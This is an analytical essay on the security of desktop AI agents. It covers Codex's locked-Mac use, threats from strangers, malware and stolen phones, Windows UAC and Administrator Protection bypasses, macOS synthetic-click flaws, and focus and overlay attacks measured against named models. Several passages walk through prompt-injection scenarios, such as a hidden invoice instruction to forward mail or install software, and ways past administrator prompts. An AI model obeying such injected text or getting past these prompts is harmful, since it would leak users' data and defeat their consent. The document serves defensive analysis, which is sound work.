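According to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026), an image OpenAI published with its announcement shows the notice "Codex is Using Your Mac" and a prompt to press any key or click to unlock. The Mac has to stay awake while Codex is using it. OpenAI's *Remote connections* tells users to keep it plugged in, and a laptop with its lid closed also needs an external display.

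At launch, locked use was available only on macOS and not in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. According to a release note reproduced by Devicebase, it was subject to the regional limits on Codex's computer use in general. OpenAI later lifted those limits, according to *Now in Europe*, a post on the company's community forum. Locked use has probably reached Europe too, but the post doesn't mention it.

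OpenAI now also offers computer use in the ChatGPT desktop app. *Using your computer and browser* explains how to set it up there but does not mention locked use. The omission is weak evidence that anything has changed, because the guide is introductory.

The manual doesn't define "trusted", explain how the plug-in recognises Codex, or say how long the authorization lasts. No outside researcher appears to have published a security test of locked use. This section therefore relies on OpenAI's own description of the safeguards, and most of the conclusions below about how well they would work are inferences from it.

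### The case for a narrow unlock

People who want an agent to work while they are away will find a way to let it. longform.social (2026) mentions Mac owners who plug in a dummy display adapter to keep the computer awake. If the realistic alternative is a Mac left unlocked all day, with the user's mail open to anyone in the room, an unlock that hides the desktop and ends when somebody touches the keyboard is a large improvement.

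The design is also narrow. OpenAI says that locked use is not a general way to unlock a Mac remotely and that other apps and local processes cannot use it to unlock the computer. The unlock requires an active task, so a Mac without one should stay locked. The manual's instructions don't require the login password, and a plug-in that can approve the unlock doesn't need it, so there is probably no stored password for an attacker to steal. Even on the unlocked desktop, Codex cannot authenticate as an administrator or approve macOS permission prompts.

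Existing tools already let someone use a computer remotely while people nearby are shut out of its screen. Windows Remote Desktop does this, and Apple's remote-administration software has a "curtain" mode that hides the screen while an administrator works. Rejecting locked use merely because the session is active behind a lock screen would mean rejecting these tools too.

A person who connects with Remote Desktop authenticates to the computer for each connection. But with locked use in Codex, the user authenticates when pairing the phone, and the Mac later unlocks because a task is active.

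OpenAI's manual says that Codex preserves "the locked screen protections" while the Mac is temporarily unlocked. This claim is too strong if a lock is meant to prevent any use of the session until the user authenticates, because the agent is using the session and nobody has authenticated at the lock screen. It may still be true that people near the Mac can neither see nor use the desktop, and that only the user's own tasks can unlock it. How well these protections work depends on who is trying to get in.

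### A stranger at the keyboard

Locked use protects best against a colleague, visitor or thief who walks up to the Mac. They see a cover, and if they press a key, the Mac locks. Automatic unlocking then stops, so they cannot wait for Codex to open the desktop again. The user loses the rest of the task, which is a reasonable trade-off.

This protection depends on Codex detecting the input and locking the Mac before the input takes effect. OpenAI doesn't say whether the first keystroke is discarded or goes to the window that has focus. If it goes to the window, a visitor who presses Enter just after Codex has filled in a payment form could submit the payment. One keystroke is unlikely to give a stranger much control. An outside tester could measure how long the Mac takes to lock and find out where the keystroke goes.

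The covers also have to stay in place while the Mac is unlocked. Codex itself puts them up, and OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to them if Codex crashes. If they are ordinary windows, they would disappear with the program, as the lock does under X11. OpenAI may have guarded against this, for instance with a second process that locks the Mac if Codex crashes. The Wayland protocol specifies what happens in a crash, and OpenAI could do the same for locked use in one sentence of its manual.

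The short authorization period is less reassuring than it seems because, by OpenAI's description, it limits only how long Codex has to perform the unlock, not how long the desktop then stays unlocked. A two-hour task could leave the session unlocked behind the covers for most of that time.

### Other software on the Mac

When a Mac locks, malware in the user's account can still access files, but it can no longer take screenshots of the user's programs or click in them. Locked use, which lets an agent operate the Mac while it is locked, gives the malware back some of that ability.

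OpenAI says that other programs cannot unlock the Mac through its plug-in. Even if that is true, a malicious program that already has the Accessibility permission could wait until Codex has unlocked the desktop, then try to click and type in the same session. Codex relocks the Mac when it detects local keyboard or pointer input, but it is unclear whether Codex counts another program's synthetic input as local. Locked use gives the malware no new permissions, since it could already have acted while the user was working, but the malware gets more time to act with nobody watching the screen.

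An attacker might also try to make Codex start the unlock. According to the manual, Codex itself checks for a trusted turn, so the check is only as reliable as Codex. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in how Codex handled arguments to commands for Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. If the user opened a malicious folder, an attacker could run code with the user's rights. A second advisory, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026), reports the same result from a flaw in how Codex handled its configuration files.

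OpenAI has fixed both flaws, and neither advisory concerns locked use. The flaws matter because the plug-in lets Codex help unlock the Mac, and Codex is a large program that regularly opens files from strangers. Whether an attacker with code running in the user's account could fake a trusted turn depends on how the plug-in verifies Codex, and only OpenAI can currently say how it does that.

### A stolen phone

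To pair a phone, the user starts at the Mac and scans a QR code with the phone, then confirms the same ChatGPT account and completes any multi-factor check or passkey step the account requires. Someone who has stolen only the account's password should therefore find it hard to add their own phone.

A thief who takes an already paired phone while it is unlocked has a much easier time. OpenAI lists these checks as part of setup, and its description doesn't suggest that the user repeats them for each task. The thief can start a task on the Mac, and the task would presumably count as active and trusted because it comes from a paired device. The thief can also use the phone to approve commands and other actions that Codex requests, such as opening the mail program.

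Locked use accounts for only part of this risk. Codex can follow instructions from the phone to run commands and read files on the Mac even when the screen is locked. Locked use also gives it access to desktop programs and the accounts they are signed in to, such as mail, chat or accounting software, which matter more to many people than their files.

On 2 June, less than two weeks after releasing locked use, OpenAI gave the ChatGPT iPhone app an optional Face ID or passcode lock for Codex, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Anyone who enables locked use should turn on this lock too, and OpenAI would do better to require it. That release did not add the lock on Android, where phone pairing also works. A user who loses the phone can manage paired devices in the Codex settings on the Mac, which is awkward for someone travelling without the Mac.

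### An agent hijacked during its task

None of the safeguards addresses an agent that goes wrong in the middle of a legitimate task. Suppose the invoice contains the hidden line about forwarding the user's other invoices. Because the user sent the task from a paired phone, the turn is active and trusted when Codex unlocks the Mac, and it remains so when Codex reads the hidden line. If the model follows that instruction, it does so on an unlocked desktop, even though the check worked as designed. The check only establishes where the task came from, so it doesn't stop a prompt injection from changing what the agent does afterward.

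An unlocked Mac with the user sitting in front of it carries the same risk, but the user might notice the mail program opening and stop the agent. With locked use, the covers hide the desktop from everyone in the room, and the user may only occasionally check the phone, which can show screenshots and approval requests. Being away from the Mac also makes it harder to follow OpenAI's manual, which advises people to stay present when a task involves accounts, payments or credentials, and to cancel it if Codex starts working in the wrong window.

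An agent should work on a locked Mac only if the task would be acceptable without supervision on an unlocked one. Copying a number from a known supplier's invoice may qualify, but working through an inbox full of messages from strangers does not, at least while the agent can also send mail.

### Refusing, disabling the lock, or storing the password

The simplest alternative is for the agent to stop when the screen locks. OpenWork, another desktop agent, doesn't offer locked-desktop use and tells users to enter passwords and handle security prompts themselves. Codex on Windows works only on the active desktop, so locking the PC presumably stops it too. Stopping leaves tasks unfinished, but it is the right default for most people because it adds no new way past the lock and no special code to the sign-in process.

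Users may weaken the screen lock to keep the agent working. Someone who finds the agent stuck after lunch three days in a row may set the lock delay to several hours, which leaves the Mac open to passers-by even when no agent is running. An agent can reduce this temptation by working through files and direct connections as much as possible, since these work while the screen is locked. Giving the agent its own session is a more thorough solution, because the agent can then work while the user's session stays locked.

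Disabling the lock altogether protects against none of the four threats, but it can make sense for a spare computer that holds no personal accounts and is kept in a locked room. On a laptop, locked use is clearly better.

Storing the login password for the agent is usually the worst choice. Locked use can open one running session, under conditions that OpenAI sets, while the password can also start an encrypted Mac, open the user's saved passwords and, if the user is an administrator, approve changes to the whole system. Anyone who obtains the password can use it until the user changes it. If the model handles the password, an injected instruction might get it to type the password into a web page. Unlocking the screen with the password also leaves the desktop visible on the monitor unless other software covers it.

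Screens handles a password more safely, because its user has to authenticate on the device in their hand before the program types anything. An agent that found the Mac locked could similarly send a request to the phone, where the user would approve that one unlock with a face or fingerprint. This would stop most phone thieves and let a person decide each time. But it would also prevent the agent from starting work while the user was asleep, which is one of the main things people want it to do.

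## Administrator prompts and permission dialogs

Even in an unlocked session, an agent needs separate approval for some actions. Suppose the hidden line in the invoice tells the agent to install a "document viewer", and the agent downloads the installer and runs it. Installing software for the whole computer requires administrator rights, so the operating system shows a dialog and waits for an answer. How well the dialog protects the user depends on how reliably an answer shows that the user approved the installation.

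### Presence, identity and consent

An answer to a permission dialog can show that a person is at the computer (presence), that they are a particular person, such as the account's owner (identity), and that they agree to the action (consent). Designers could often ignore these distinctions because whoever clicked "Yes" was usually a person, most likely the owner, who had presumably read the text. Once an agent can click, a click on an ordinary dialog doesn't even show that a person is present.

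| Answer | Can an agent produce it? | Presence | Identity | Consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Click on an ordinary dialog | Yes | No | No | No |
| Click on a dialog that rejects synthetic input | Only through hardware such as a KVM unit | Usually | No | Partly |
| Typed password | Yes, if it has the password and can reach the dialog | No | Only that the typist knows the password | Partly, if the user typed it for this request |
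| Fingerprint | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Touch on a hardware key | No | Yes | Only that someone has the key; a PIN adds more | Partly |

A hardware key is a small device that holds a secret and normally needs a touch before it responds. Anyone holding the key can touch it, so many systems also ask for a PIN. Face recognition is slightly weaker evidence of consent than a fingerprint, because a camera can recognise an owner who is only looking at the screen. A dialog that uses face recognition should also require a deliberate press.

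Even a fingerprint is incomplete evidence of consent. Suppose the user is at the desk when the installer's dialog appears. They know the agent is working on the invoice, assume it needs the viewer, and touch the sensor. The fingerprint shows that the user is there, but they would have refused if they had known that the request came from a stranger's invoice.

Administrator prompts usually name a program, and an approved program can do almost anything, so more precise wording in the dialog would help only to a degree. James Forshaw of Google Project Zero points out that the program named in a Windows prompt doesn't necessarily match what is about to happen with administrator rights.

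### User Account Control

User Account Control (UAC) is the part of Windows that prompts the user before a program gets administrator rights. An administrator normally sees a "Yes" and a "No" button, so the prompt asks for consent without checking identity. A standard user, who has no administrator rights, needs an administrator's credentials to proceed. Companies can make Windows refuse such requests automatically. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control*, most organisations whose staff work as standard users do this to reduce help desk calls.

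According to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, the User Account Control prompt appears on the secure desktop by default, so the agent cannot see or click it, and the installation waits for a person. A click on "Yes" is therefore reasonable evidence that a person is present, although an agent working through a KVM (keyboard, video and mouse) device could still click it.

If an administrator turns this protection off, all prompts appear on the user's ordinary desktop, according to Microsoft's *UAC Architecture*. UIPI should still stop an agent at Medium integrity from clicking "Yes". But the agent can see the prompt, a UI Access program can operate it, and a hostile program can draw a convincing fake. Microsoft offers a setting that doesn't dim the desktop, meant for computers that take a long time to dim it, but slow dimming is a poor reason to give up the protection on a machine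 that runs an agent.

UAC is much weaker against malware than against an agent's clicks. An administrator's limited and privileged programs run under the same account and share its files and settings. Windows 7 added another weakness because, to reduce the number of prompts, Microsoft let selected Windows programs gain administrator rights automatically. Attackers learned to misuse those programs. Forshaw cites a public collection of 81 techniques for getting past UAC. Microsoft has fixed some of them, but others still work on the latest version of Windows 11.

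Microsoft classes UAC as a defence-in-depth feature, which adds protection but may have limits by design, and by default does not issue security updates for ways around it. The secure desktop can stop the agent from approving the "document viewer", but if the agent runs a malicious program without administrator rights, that program may be able to gain them without triggering a prompt.

### Administrator Protection

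Microsoft built Administrator Protection to close this gap. The feature replaces the ordinary UAC prompt for administrators and moves privileged work into a separate account. For the installer in the example, it would work like this:

1. The user signs in as an administrator, but Windows gives their programs, including the agent, only limited rights.
2. The installer asks for administrator rights. Windows shows a prompt and asks the user to verify their identity with Windows Hello, its sign-in system.
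3. After approval, Windows signs in to a hidden administrator account linked to the user's. This account has its own profile, the folder and settings that belong to one user.
4. The installer runs under the hidden account. When it finishes, Windows destroys its access token, and the next administrative task needs a new approval.

The hidden account has no password. Chester (2025), in *Administrator Protection Review*, examined a test version and found that Windows would create a token for the account only if a highly privileged process on an approved list requested it. The only program on the list was the one that displays the UAC prompt.

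Administrator Protection also ends the automatic approvals that Microsoft introduced in Windows 7. Users therefore see more prompts and could start approving them without reading them. But the exempt Windows programs can no longer gain administrator rights silently when an agent starts them.

The identity check is also an improvement, though its strength depends on the method. IT-Administrator's *Administratorschutz in Windows 11 aktivieren* lists a PIN, a fingerprint, face recognition and a hardware key. Software can type a PIN if it knows the number and can reach the prompt. The secure desktop normally blocks the agent from doing so, but a harness connected through a KVM could type a PIN that the user had given it, though it could not supply a fingerprint.

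Separate profiles can confuse an agent that works across both accounts. As Chester notes, files that a privileged program saves to its desktop or downloads folder may belong to the hidden account. An agent looking for the installer's output on the user's desktop might find nothing and start the installation again.

### Nine bypasses and a failed assumption

Microsoft asked Forshaw to examine the feature before its release. UAC had never been a firm security boundary, but Microsoft wanted this replacement to be one it could defend. It assured him it would fix any flaws he found. In 2026, Google Project Zero reported that he had found nine ways for a limited program to gain full administrator rights without prompting the user. Microsoft has fixed all nine, some before the release and others in later security updates.

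Five of the nine stemmed from UI Access, the exemption for assistive software. Administrator Protection put privileged work in a hidden account to keep a limited user's programs from tampering with it, but this separation did not cover UI Access programs. Windows still started them under the limited user's own account, with the user's files and settings, and raised them to High integrity without a prompt. At that level they could take control of administrator programs on the same desktop, even though those programs ran under the hidden account.

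There were earlier signs of the weakness. In June 2025, Chester observed that a UI Access program could still operate the window of a program the user had approved, and that Microsoft described its protection against UI Access bypasses as partial in its documentation. Microsoft has since changed the design so that UI Access programs run with a reduced version of the hidden administrator's token. Google Project Zero says this removes the problem of the shared profile. Arbitrary code that reaches High integrity by another route can still defeat the feature.

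The remaining four flaws included old UAC problems that Microsoft had not removed and mistakes in the new code. Forshaw's most interesting example combined five separate Windows behaviours to let a limited program interfere with a privileged one. He had known of the underlying oddity for years but never found a practical use for it. Administrator Protection made it exploitable by creating a new logon session for each approval.

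That example supports Forshaw's criticism that Microsoft made small changes to UAC when it could have been bolder. He would have preferred a system that let users grant a program specific extra powers for a particular task. This would suit agents especially well, because a user could let an agent change the clock without also letting it install software, and the dialog could name the action it was about to allow. Such a system would be hard to make compatible with existing software, since many Windows programs expect administrator rights to cover everything.

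Forshaw still judges the feature better than ordinary UAC, provided Microsoft eventually turns it on by default and fixes silent bypasses. Neither is assured yet. Microsoft first released the feature in October 2025 and disabled it from 1 December because of an application compatibility problem, which Forshaw thought unlikely to be related to his findings. It began rolling out again on 27 August 2026, off by default, according to Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026).

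Those release notes also say that Administrator Protection "is not classified as a formal security boundary", which is a retreat from the original aim. Microsoft generally promises security updates only for serious flaws that break a boundary or certain security features, and it treats a component as a boundary only if it explicitly names it as one. Microsoft lists the separation between two users as a boundary, so a researcher could argue that a bypass into the hidden account deserves a fix, but it is unclear whether Microsoft would agree.

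Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) claims that malware can no longer silently acquire administrator rights. That claim is too strong, because the feature has had nine silent bypasses and Microsoft declines to call it a security boundary.

The feature is available on Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions, but not yet on Windows Server or Microsoft's cloud desktops. Microsoft's recommended security settings for businesses turn it on, so some companies will already have it. IT-Administrator advises testing it with a small group first, since Microsoft has confirmed that people without administrator rights may be unable to connect by Remote Desktop while it is active.

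A person who runs a desktop agent as an administrator should probably still turn it on, if their programs work with it. Using a standard account is safer still, and Forshaw recommends doing so with any version of UAC.

### Synthetic clicks on macOS prompts

macOS can identify which process generated an input event. It can therefore accept a synthetic click on a spreadsheet's toolbar and ignore one on the "Allow" button of a security dialog. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who specialises in the Mac, found several ways past this protection between 2017 and 2019.

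The first concerned the keychain, where macOS stores saved passwords. When a program requested a password, the user could approve the request with a click, and Wardle found that an ordinary program could generate that click. In October 2017 Apple changed the prompt to require the user's password, so a program that could click but didn't have the password could no longer approve the request.

In August 2018 Wardle showed that macOS could still accept a synthetic click as genuine. The system was supposed to reject such clicks on the dialog that approves kernel extensions, which are add-ons that run in the core of the operating system, but a malformed series of mouse events got past the check. Wardle said he discovered this through a mistake in his own code.

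macOS Mojave, released that September, made programs obtain the user's Accessibility permission before they could send synthetic input to other programs. But in June 2019 Wardle reported that Mojave contained a list of applications exempt from this rule, apparently for compatibility. macOS verified who had signed a listed application without checking that all its files were unchanged, so a tampered copy could keep the exemption. Windows had a similar problem with UI Access. Both systems granted an exemption to a trusted program and then failed to make sure that only the trusted program's code could use it.

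These flaws no longer exist, but Mojave's rule still stops malware that lacks Accessibility permission. It doesn't stop Codex or Claude, which already have the permission. The restraints on them at a security dialog are any special protection macOS gives the dialog, the need for a password or fingerprint, and the agent's own rules.

Apple doesn't appear to publish a list of the dialogs that reject clicks even from programs with Accessibility permission, so developers who rely on this behaviour should test it on every macOS release. Password dialogs are a more predictable defence because an agent can't approve them without knowing the password.

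### Rules in the agent and rules in the system

OpenAI's manual doesn't specify whether the operating system or Codex itself enforces the rule against authenticating as an administrator or approving security and privacy prompts. If someone hijacks the agent, a rule in the agent's software may fail too, but the operating system can still block the click.

On Windows, the secure desktop largely prevents Codex from approving administrator prompts, whatever Codex tries. On the Mac, Codex cannot complete an administrator's password prompt without the password or a fingerprint. This protection disappears if the user types the password into a chat or leaves it in a note that Codex can read.

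Privacy prompts, such as a request to use the camera, are harder to judge because a person can usually approve them with a click. macOS may reject the agent's click, or Codex may refuse to send it. Codex already limits itself to applications the user has allowed, and a similar check could exclude system dialogs. This check would be reasonably strong if it ran in the harness, where the model cannot change it, but weak if it were only an instruction to the model. An outside tester could find out whether macOS blocks the click by giving a simple test program the same permissions as Codex and having it try to press the button.

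According to OpenAI, shell commands follow Codex's separate sandbox and approval settings. A user who loosens those settings could let the agent change the system without triggering any dialog that the rule covers.

OpenWork's advice that users handle security prompts themselves is sound, but nothing enforces it. A stronger safeguard is to run the agent under a standard Windows account and set Windows to refuse that account's requests for administrator rights. The installer in the example would then get an error message, and neither the agent nor a distracted user could approve it from that account. The drawback is that someone has to switch to an administrator account for legitimate installations.

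Windows may eventually be able to apply rules specific to agents. The August 2026 update added a preview feature that attaches an identifier to an agent's process. Microsoft says that Windows protects the identifier, passes it on to any program the agent starts, and includes it when the agent signs in through a Windows account service. In the example, the installer would carry the agent's identifier, so a prompt could show that an agent had started the installer, which is what the user most needed to know. Microsoft's description doesn't mention this use, and the identifier works only if an authorised component attaches it.

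### The accessibility objection

Many disabled people operate a computer entirely through synthetic input. Someone who cannot use a mouse may speak commands or select keys on an on-screen keyboard, and software turns those choices into clicks and keystrokes. If security dialogs rejected all synthetic input, which would be the simplest rule, these users could not approve a software update on their own computer without asking another person to press the button. They would lose independence and privacy, and the dialogs would block decisions they had considered and made themselves.

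This objection rules out a blanket ban, but it doesn't justify letting every program that can click answer security dialogs. Microsoft's compromise was UI Access. The five bypasses that depended on it show that every exempt program became a possible way into the administrator's account, even on computers whose owners used no assistive software.

Windows can also run assistive programs on the secure desktop. This lets a person answer the prompt with an on-screen keyboard while still blocking an agent in the ordinary session. It is a better compromise because it allows only the software needed at the prompt. However, a user's preferred program may not run there or may lose its personal settings, so the built-in tools have to be good enough for people who depend on them.

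Another Windows policy takes the opposite approach and makes the prompt accessible to assistive software. Microsoft's *User Account Control Group Policy and registry key settings* says that the policy lets UI Access programs, including the Remote Assistance support tool, turn off the secure desktop for a standard user's prompts. A remote helper can then see and answer these prompts, but an agent's screenshots can also capture them. Companies should enable the policy only for people who need it, and preferably not on machines that run agents.

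Fingerprints and hardware keys let a person approve a request without clicking, but some people cannot reach a sensor or touch a key, and face recognition doesn't work for everyone. If the fallback is a PIN entered through an on-screen keyboard, the dialog has to accept synthetic input again. A fair system would offer several methods and let users who can touch a sensor switch off the weaker ones.

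Windows has begun to label agents, which could let it refuse approvals from a labelled agent and still accept them from a screen reader. Malware would not label itself, so the existing checks on assistive programs would have to stay. But the label would help when a legitimate agent follows a hidden instruction, since its vendor has no reason to conceal that the program is an agent.

Administrator prompts are hardest to handle when a disabled user relies on the agent as assistive technology. Someone who cannot use a keyboard might ask the agent to install a program and expect it to answer the prompt. Blocking the agent from answering would exclude such users again, which UI Access was meant to prevent. But if the agent could answer freely, instructions hidden in an invoice could direct it to run an installer and approve the prompt. Instead, the agent could read the prompt aloud, and a separate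 part of the operating system could take the user's answer, by voice or from a switch device that the agent cannot imitate. This would take more work than letting the agent answer every prompt, but it would leave the decision with the user.

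## Which window receives the agent's keystrokes and passwords

A dialog can cause trouble by receiving keystrokes meant for another window, as the calendar reminder did with the digits for cell B7. The secure desktop keeps stray keystrokes away from most Windows administrator prompts, but few other windows have this protection. Typing into the wrong window matters most when the text is a password, because the user cannot take it back from a chat window or a stranger's website.

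### How input finds its target

Unlike clicks, which go wrong when something moves or covers their target, keystrokes go to whatever has keyboard focus. They can reach the wrong window while the intended one stays visible, or the wrong text box within the right window.

Programs take focus for ordinary reasons, such as reporting a finished update or asking where to save a download. Windows limits which programs can bring themselves to the front, but the limits have exceptions and don't apply when the program already in front opens a dialog. If the user and the agent share a desktop, the user can also move focus by clicking in another window.

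A screenshot doesn't always show which window has keyboard focus. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand changes on a desktop, treats focus as hidden state, along with the current selection and the clipboard. Two desktops can look almost identical even though the next keystroke would go to a different place in each. The only visible clue may be a thin text cursor, which blinks and can disappear when the harness shrinks the image. Instead of inferring focus from the screenshot, a harness can query the operating system for the window and control that have it.

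Some harnesses can send input to an application that doesn't have focus. On macOS, Kiro, an AI development tool from Amazon, can send input to the target application alone, according to Kiro's *Computer Use* (2026). A calendar reminder then can't receive text meant for a spreadsheet, though a dialog inside the spreadsheet program still might. On Windows, Kiro moves the real pointer when it clicks or drags at a screen position.

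### How long the gap lasts

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed the gap between screenshot and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on an Ubuntu virtual machine. Over ten tasks from OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, the gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. These figures are rough because they come from only ten tasks on one machine. An earlier study of Android phones found gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds. The gap can't be shorter than the model's computation time, so faster models will shorten it.

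An accurate model can still fail because of this delay. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) showed an agent the same changing screen on the same schedule in two conditions. The agent succeeded in 96% of trials when its chance to respond lasted until it acted, and in 29% when the chance could pass. The five tasks include a notification that disappears, a button that moves and a login code that expires. Chen and Wang chose tasks in which delay causes failure, so the 29% rate is weak evidence of how agents perform in office work, but the comparison isolates delay as the cause of the drop.

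They also found a remedy that doesn't need a faster model. In one task the agent had to click a moving balloon. At the higher speeds it always missed when it aimed at the balloon's original position, but always hit when the software moved the click to the latest position just before sending it, even though the model took equally long in both cases. This correction is less suitable for a payment button. If "Confirm" has moved because the page has changed, the agent should look again before it clicks.

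Ordinary tests tend to miss the problem. *ENVS* (2026) notes that OSWorld normally assumes nothing else is active on the desktop, and describes a noisier version in which a simulated user opens and uses other programs while the agent works. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), summarising several earlier studies, reports large drops in success when researchers added notifications, unexpected events or fake loading pages. A success rate from a quiet test machine may therefore overstate how well an agent will do on a desktop where mail, chat and updates are running.

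### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that dialogs which steal focus appear at random, once in 10 minutes on average, and that the agent acts 3 seconds after each screenshot. These numbers are invented for illustration. With λ for the rate of dialogs and Δ for the gap, the chance that a dialog appears during one gap is

1 − e^(−λΔ) = 1 − e^(−3/600) ≈ 0.5%.

For a task with n = 200 actions, the chance of at least one such dialog is

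1 − e^(−nλΔ) = 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%.

Suppose the harness checks focus again 50 milliseconds before it types and doesn't type if focus has moved. Only a dialog that appears in those last 50 milliseconds can then receive the keystrokes. The exponent falls from 1 to 200 × 0.05 / 600, or about 0.017, and the chance over the whole task falls to about 1.7%.

On average, a dialog still appears during one of the 200 actions, but with the recheck the agent pauses and takes a new screenshot instead of typing into it. Without the recheck, Enter or the space bar could press a button in the dialog, though many other misdelivered keystrokes would do no harm, since a dialog with no text box ignores digits.

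Using Xu's average gap of 6.51 seconds instead of 3 raises the figure without a recheck from 63% to about 89%. The figure also rises if the harness runs several actions from one screenshot, because the later actions wait longer. The formula multiplies the three quantities, so halving the number of interruptions helps as much as halving the gap. Turning on "Do Not Disturb" before a long task is an easy precaution, at least against programs that respect it.

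Checking which window has focus before the first keystroke doesn't protect the rest of the text, because a dialog can take focus while the harness is typing. Typing 40 characters at 25 milliseconds each, for example, takes a second. The harness can check again between short bursts of keystrokes. If the application allows it, a better option is to set the field's whole value through the accessibility tree, which identifies the field and doesn't depend on focus.

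### What a recheck catches

In *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested ten open-source agents in a browser on 14 tasks, nine they built themselves and five taken from real websites. In each task, the page changed between the agent's observation and its action. Seven agents failed all 14 tasks. These agents clicked at screen positions, so an advertisement that loaded late could end up under the click.

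The other three agents named the page element they wanted to press, and they resisted all five tasks that changed the layout. The action followed the element if it had moved and usually failed if it was gone, which is safer than pressing something else. But these agents failed the remaining nine tasks too, because the result of pressing a button can change even when the button stays in place. In one task, the user allowed the agent to buy a ticket for up to $600. The price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided to buy, and the agent bought it anyway.

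Adding a warning about page changes to the model's instructions made no measurable difference. The researchers then added software to one of the agents that recorded every relevant change to the page while the model was planning, and cancelled the action if it found any. In ten runs of each task, the agent failed all 14 tasks without this check and none with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left about 0.13 seconds uncovered, which in the calculation above would mean a chance of roughly 4% over 200 actions. Many websites refresh advertisements constantly, so the check will sometimes stop an agent unnecessarily.

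Xu studied an attack in which another program in the user's session kept a window hidden until the agent had taken its screenshot, then placed it over a "Place Order" button. The window received all 45 of Claude Opus 4.6's clicks, 57.8% of GPT-4o's and none of Qwen3.6-plus's. It covered the spot where Claude tends to click, and Qwen's clicks missed it only because they landed slightly lower. Xu argues that an attacker could move the window to suit the model, which is plausible but untested.

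Xu's recheck takes a second screenshot just before the click and compares the area around the target, the rest of the screen and the list of open windows. This takes less than 0.1 seconds. With Claude, the recheck stopped all 180 attempts to cover or distract from the target, although more than half of those attempts also failed without it.

The recheck raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but that is too few to show that false alarms are rare. If one harmless action in ten triggered it, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no false alarms in 30 trials. The check also stops the agent when more than 0.2% of the screen changes. On a 1920 by 1080 display, that is about 64 by 64 pixels, so a playing video would probably stop the agent. Anyone using this check on a busy desktop would have to loosen it and accept some missed changes.

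The attack is also less useful to an attacker than its success rate suggests. The attacker must already be running a program in the session, and a click on that program's own window doesn't transfer money or place an order. Keystrokes are more useful. macOS and Wayland restrict a program's ability to read what the user types into other windows, but if the attacker's window takes focus at the right moment, the agent may type a password into it.

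### What a recheck misses

Xu also tested a web page change that redirected an order without altering any visible pixels. The recheck missed it in 44 of 45 trials, and an unrelated animation caused the one alarm. Software that monitors the page's structure, like that of Jiang and colleagues, can better detect such a change, but it works only in the browser. An agent that moves between a browser and desktop programs needs both kinds of check.

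A fake dialog in the right application is even harder to detect. Suppose the agent is working in the browser and a web page draws a box that looks like a Microsoft sign-in window. Comparing the current window and screen with the agent's earlier screenshot won't reveal the fake, because the browser has focus, the box was already in the screenshot, and nothing has changed since.

A recheck also fails to catch the model's own mistakes. If the model mistakes a chat box for the spreadsheet's search field, the recheck only confirms that the chat box is still there.

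### Where a password can leak

Suppose the supplier stops emailing invoices and asks the user to download them from a password-protected website. Typing the password into the agent's chat is the simplest way to let the agent sign in, but it exposes the password more than any other method.

The password is then part of the model's context, the text and images the model works from. Unless the harness removes it, the password usually goes to the vendor's servers again at every later step. An attacker could use an instruction injected into a web page to try to get the model to repeat the password hours after the agent has signed in. The only reliable remedy is to change the password afterwards.

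Screenshots can capture a password that the user never gave the agent, for example in a notes file, an open password manager or a field with "show password" turned on. One-time codes often appear in plain text in notifications. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) warns that stored screenshot histories can breach the user's privacy, so a secret can remain at risk after it leaves the screen.

Passwords and other text can also leak through the clipboard. When a person copies a password from a password manager, other programs in the session can read it. A harness may also use the clipboard to paste long text. OpenAI says Codex can interact with the clipboard in the application it is operating. Some systems also keep a clipboard history or sync the clipboard to the user's other devices. Giving the agent its own clipboard would help, which usually requires a separate session.

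A log detailed enough to explain a misdirected keystroke may also contain the password. In *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation at scale*, Microsoft promises step-by-step action logs and a replay with screenshots for agents that companies build in Copilot Studio. Companies can leave out the screenshots and can keep the logs for anywhere from seven days to indefinitely. Kiro writes every call to an audit log, including calls it didn't allow, but its guide doesn't specify whether the log includes typed text. A sensible log would record that the agent filled the password field but omit the characters it typed.

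The model's written reasoning can leak too. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) changed the logging code of an agent built on OpenAI's Operator model so that it wrote its reasoning to a desktop file called "admin_only.txt", which the user could read. The experiment shows how easily internal text, including any password in it, can end up where other people can read it. Because the researchers changed the code themselves, it doesn't show that an agent would choose such a file unprompted.

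An agent can also type a password into the wrong field, as people do. Bitsplitting, a Mac developer's blog, describes sitting down at a computer that seems to be locked, typing the password by habit and finding it in a chat window. An agent that then pressed Enter would send the password as a message. Even typing it into the neighboring username box is risky, because the box shows the characters and the website may log them.

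A keylogger, a program that records keystrokes, can capture a password even when it goes to the correct field. This generally works whether the user or the harness produced the keystrokes.

### Masked fields and Secure Event Input

A masked field shows dots in place of the characters typed. The standard macOS password field does this automatically, according to Tenable's security audit file *NIST macOS Big Sur 800 171 v1.4.0.audit*. Masking hides the password from people who can see the screen and from the agent's screenshots.

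The application still holds the real characters of a masked password. *LoginTrap* (Guo et al., 2026) cites research reporting that malicious scripts and browser extensions can read a password after the browser has filled it into a page. Masking also makes errors harder to notice, because ten dots look the same whether or not the agent typed the right ten characters. It doesn't help with secrets entered in ordinary text boxes, which developers often use for one-time codes.

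macOS has a defense against keyloggers called Secure Event Input, which dates from Mac OS X 10.3, according to Krypted, a blog for Mac administrators. *Finding the app/process that's using Secure Input* explains that while it is on, only the frontmost application can read keystrokes, even if the user has given other programs permission to monitor typing. Windows has no close equivalent for ordinary password fields.

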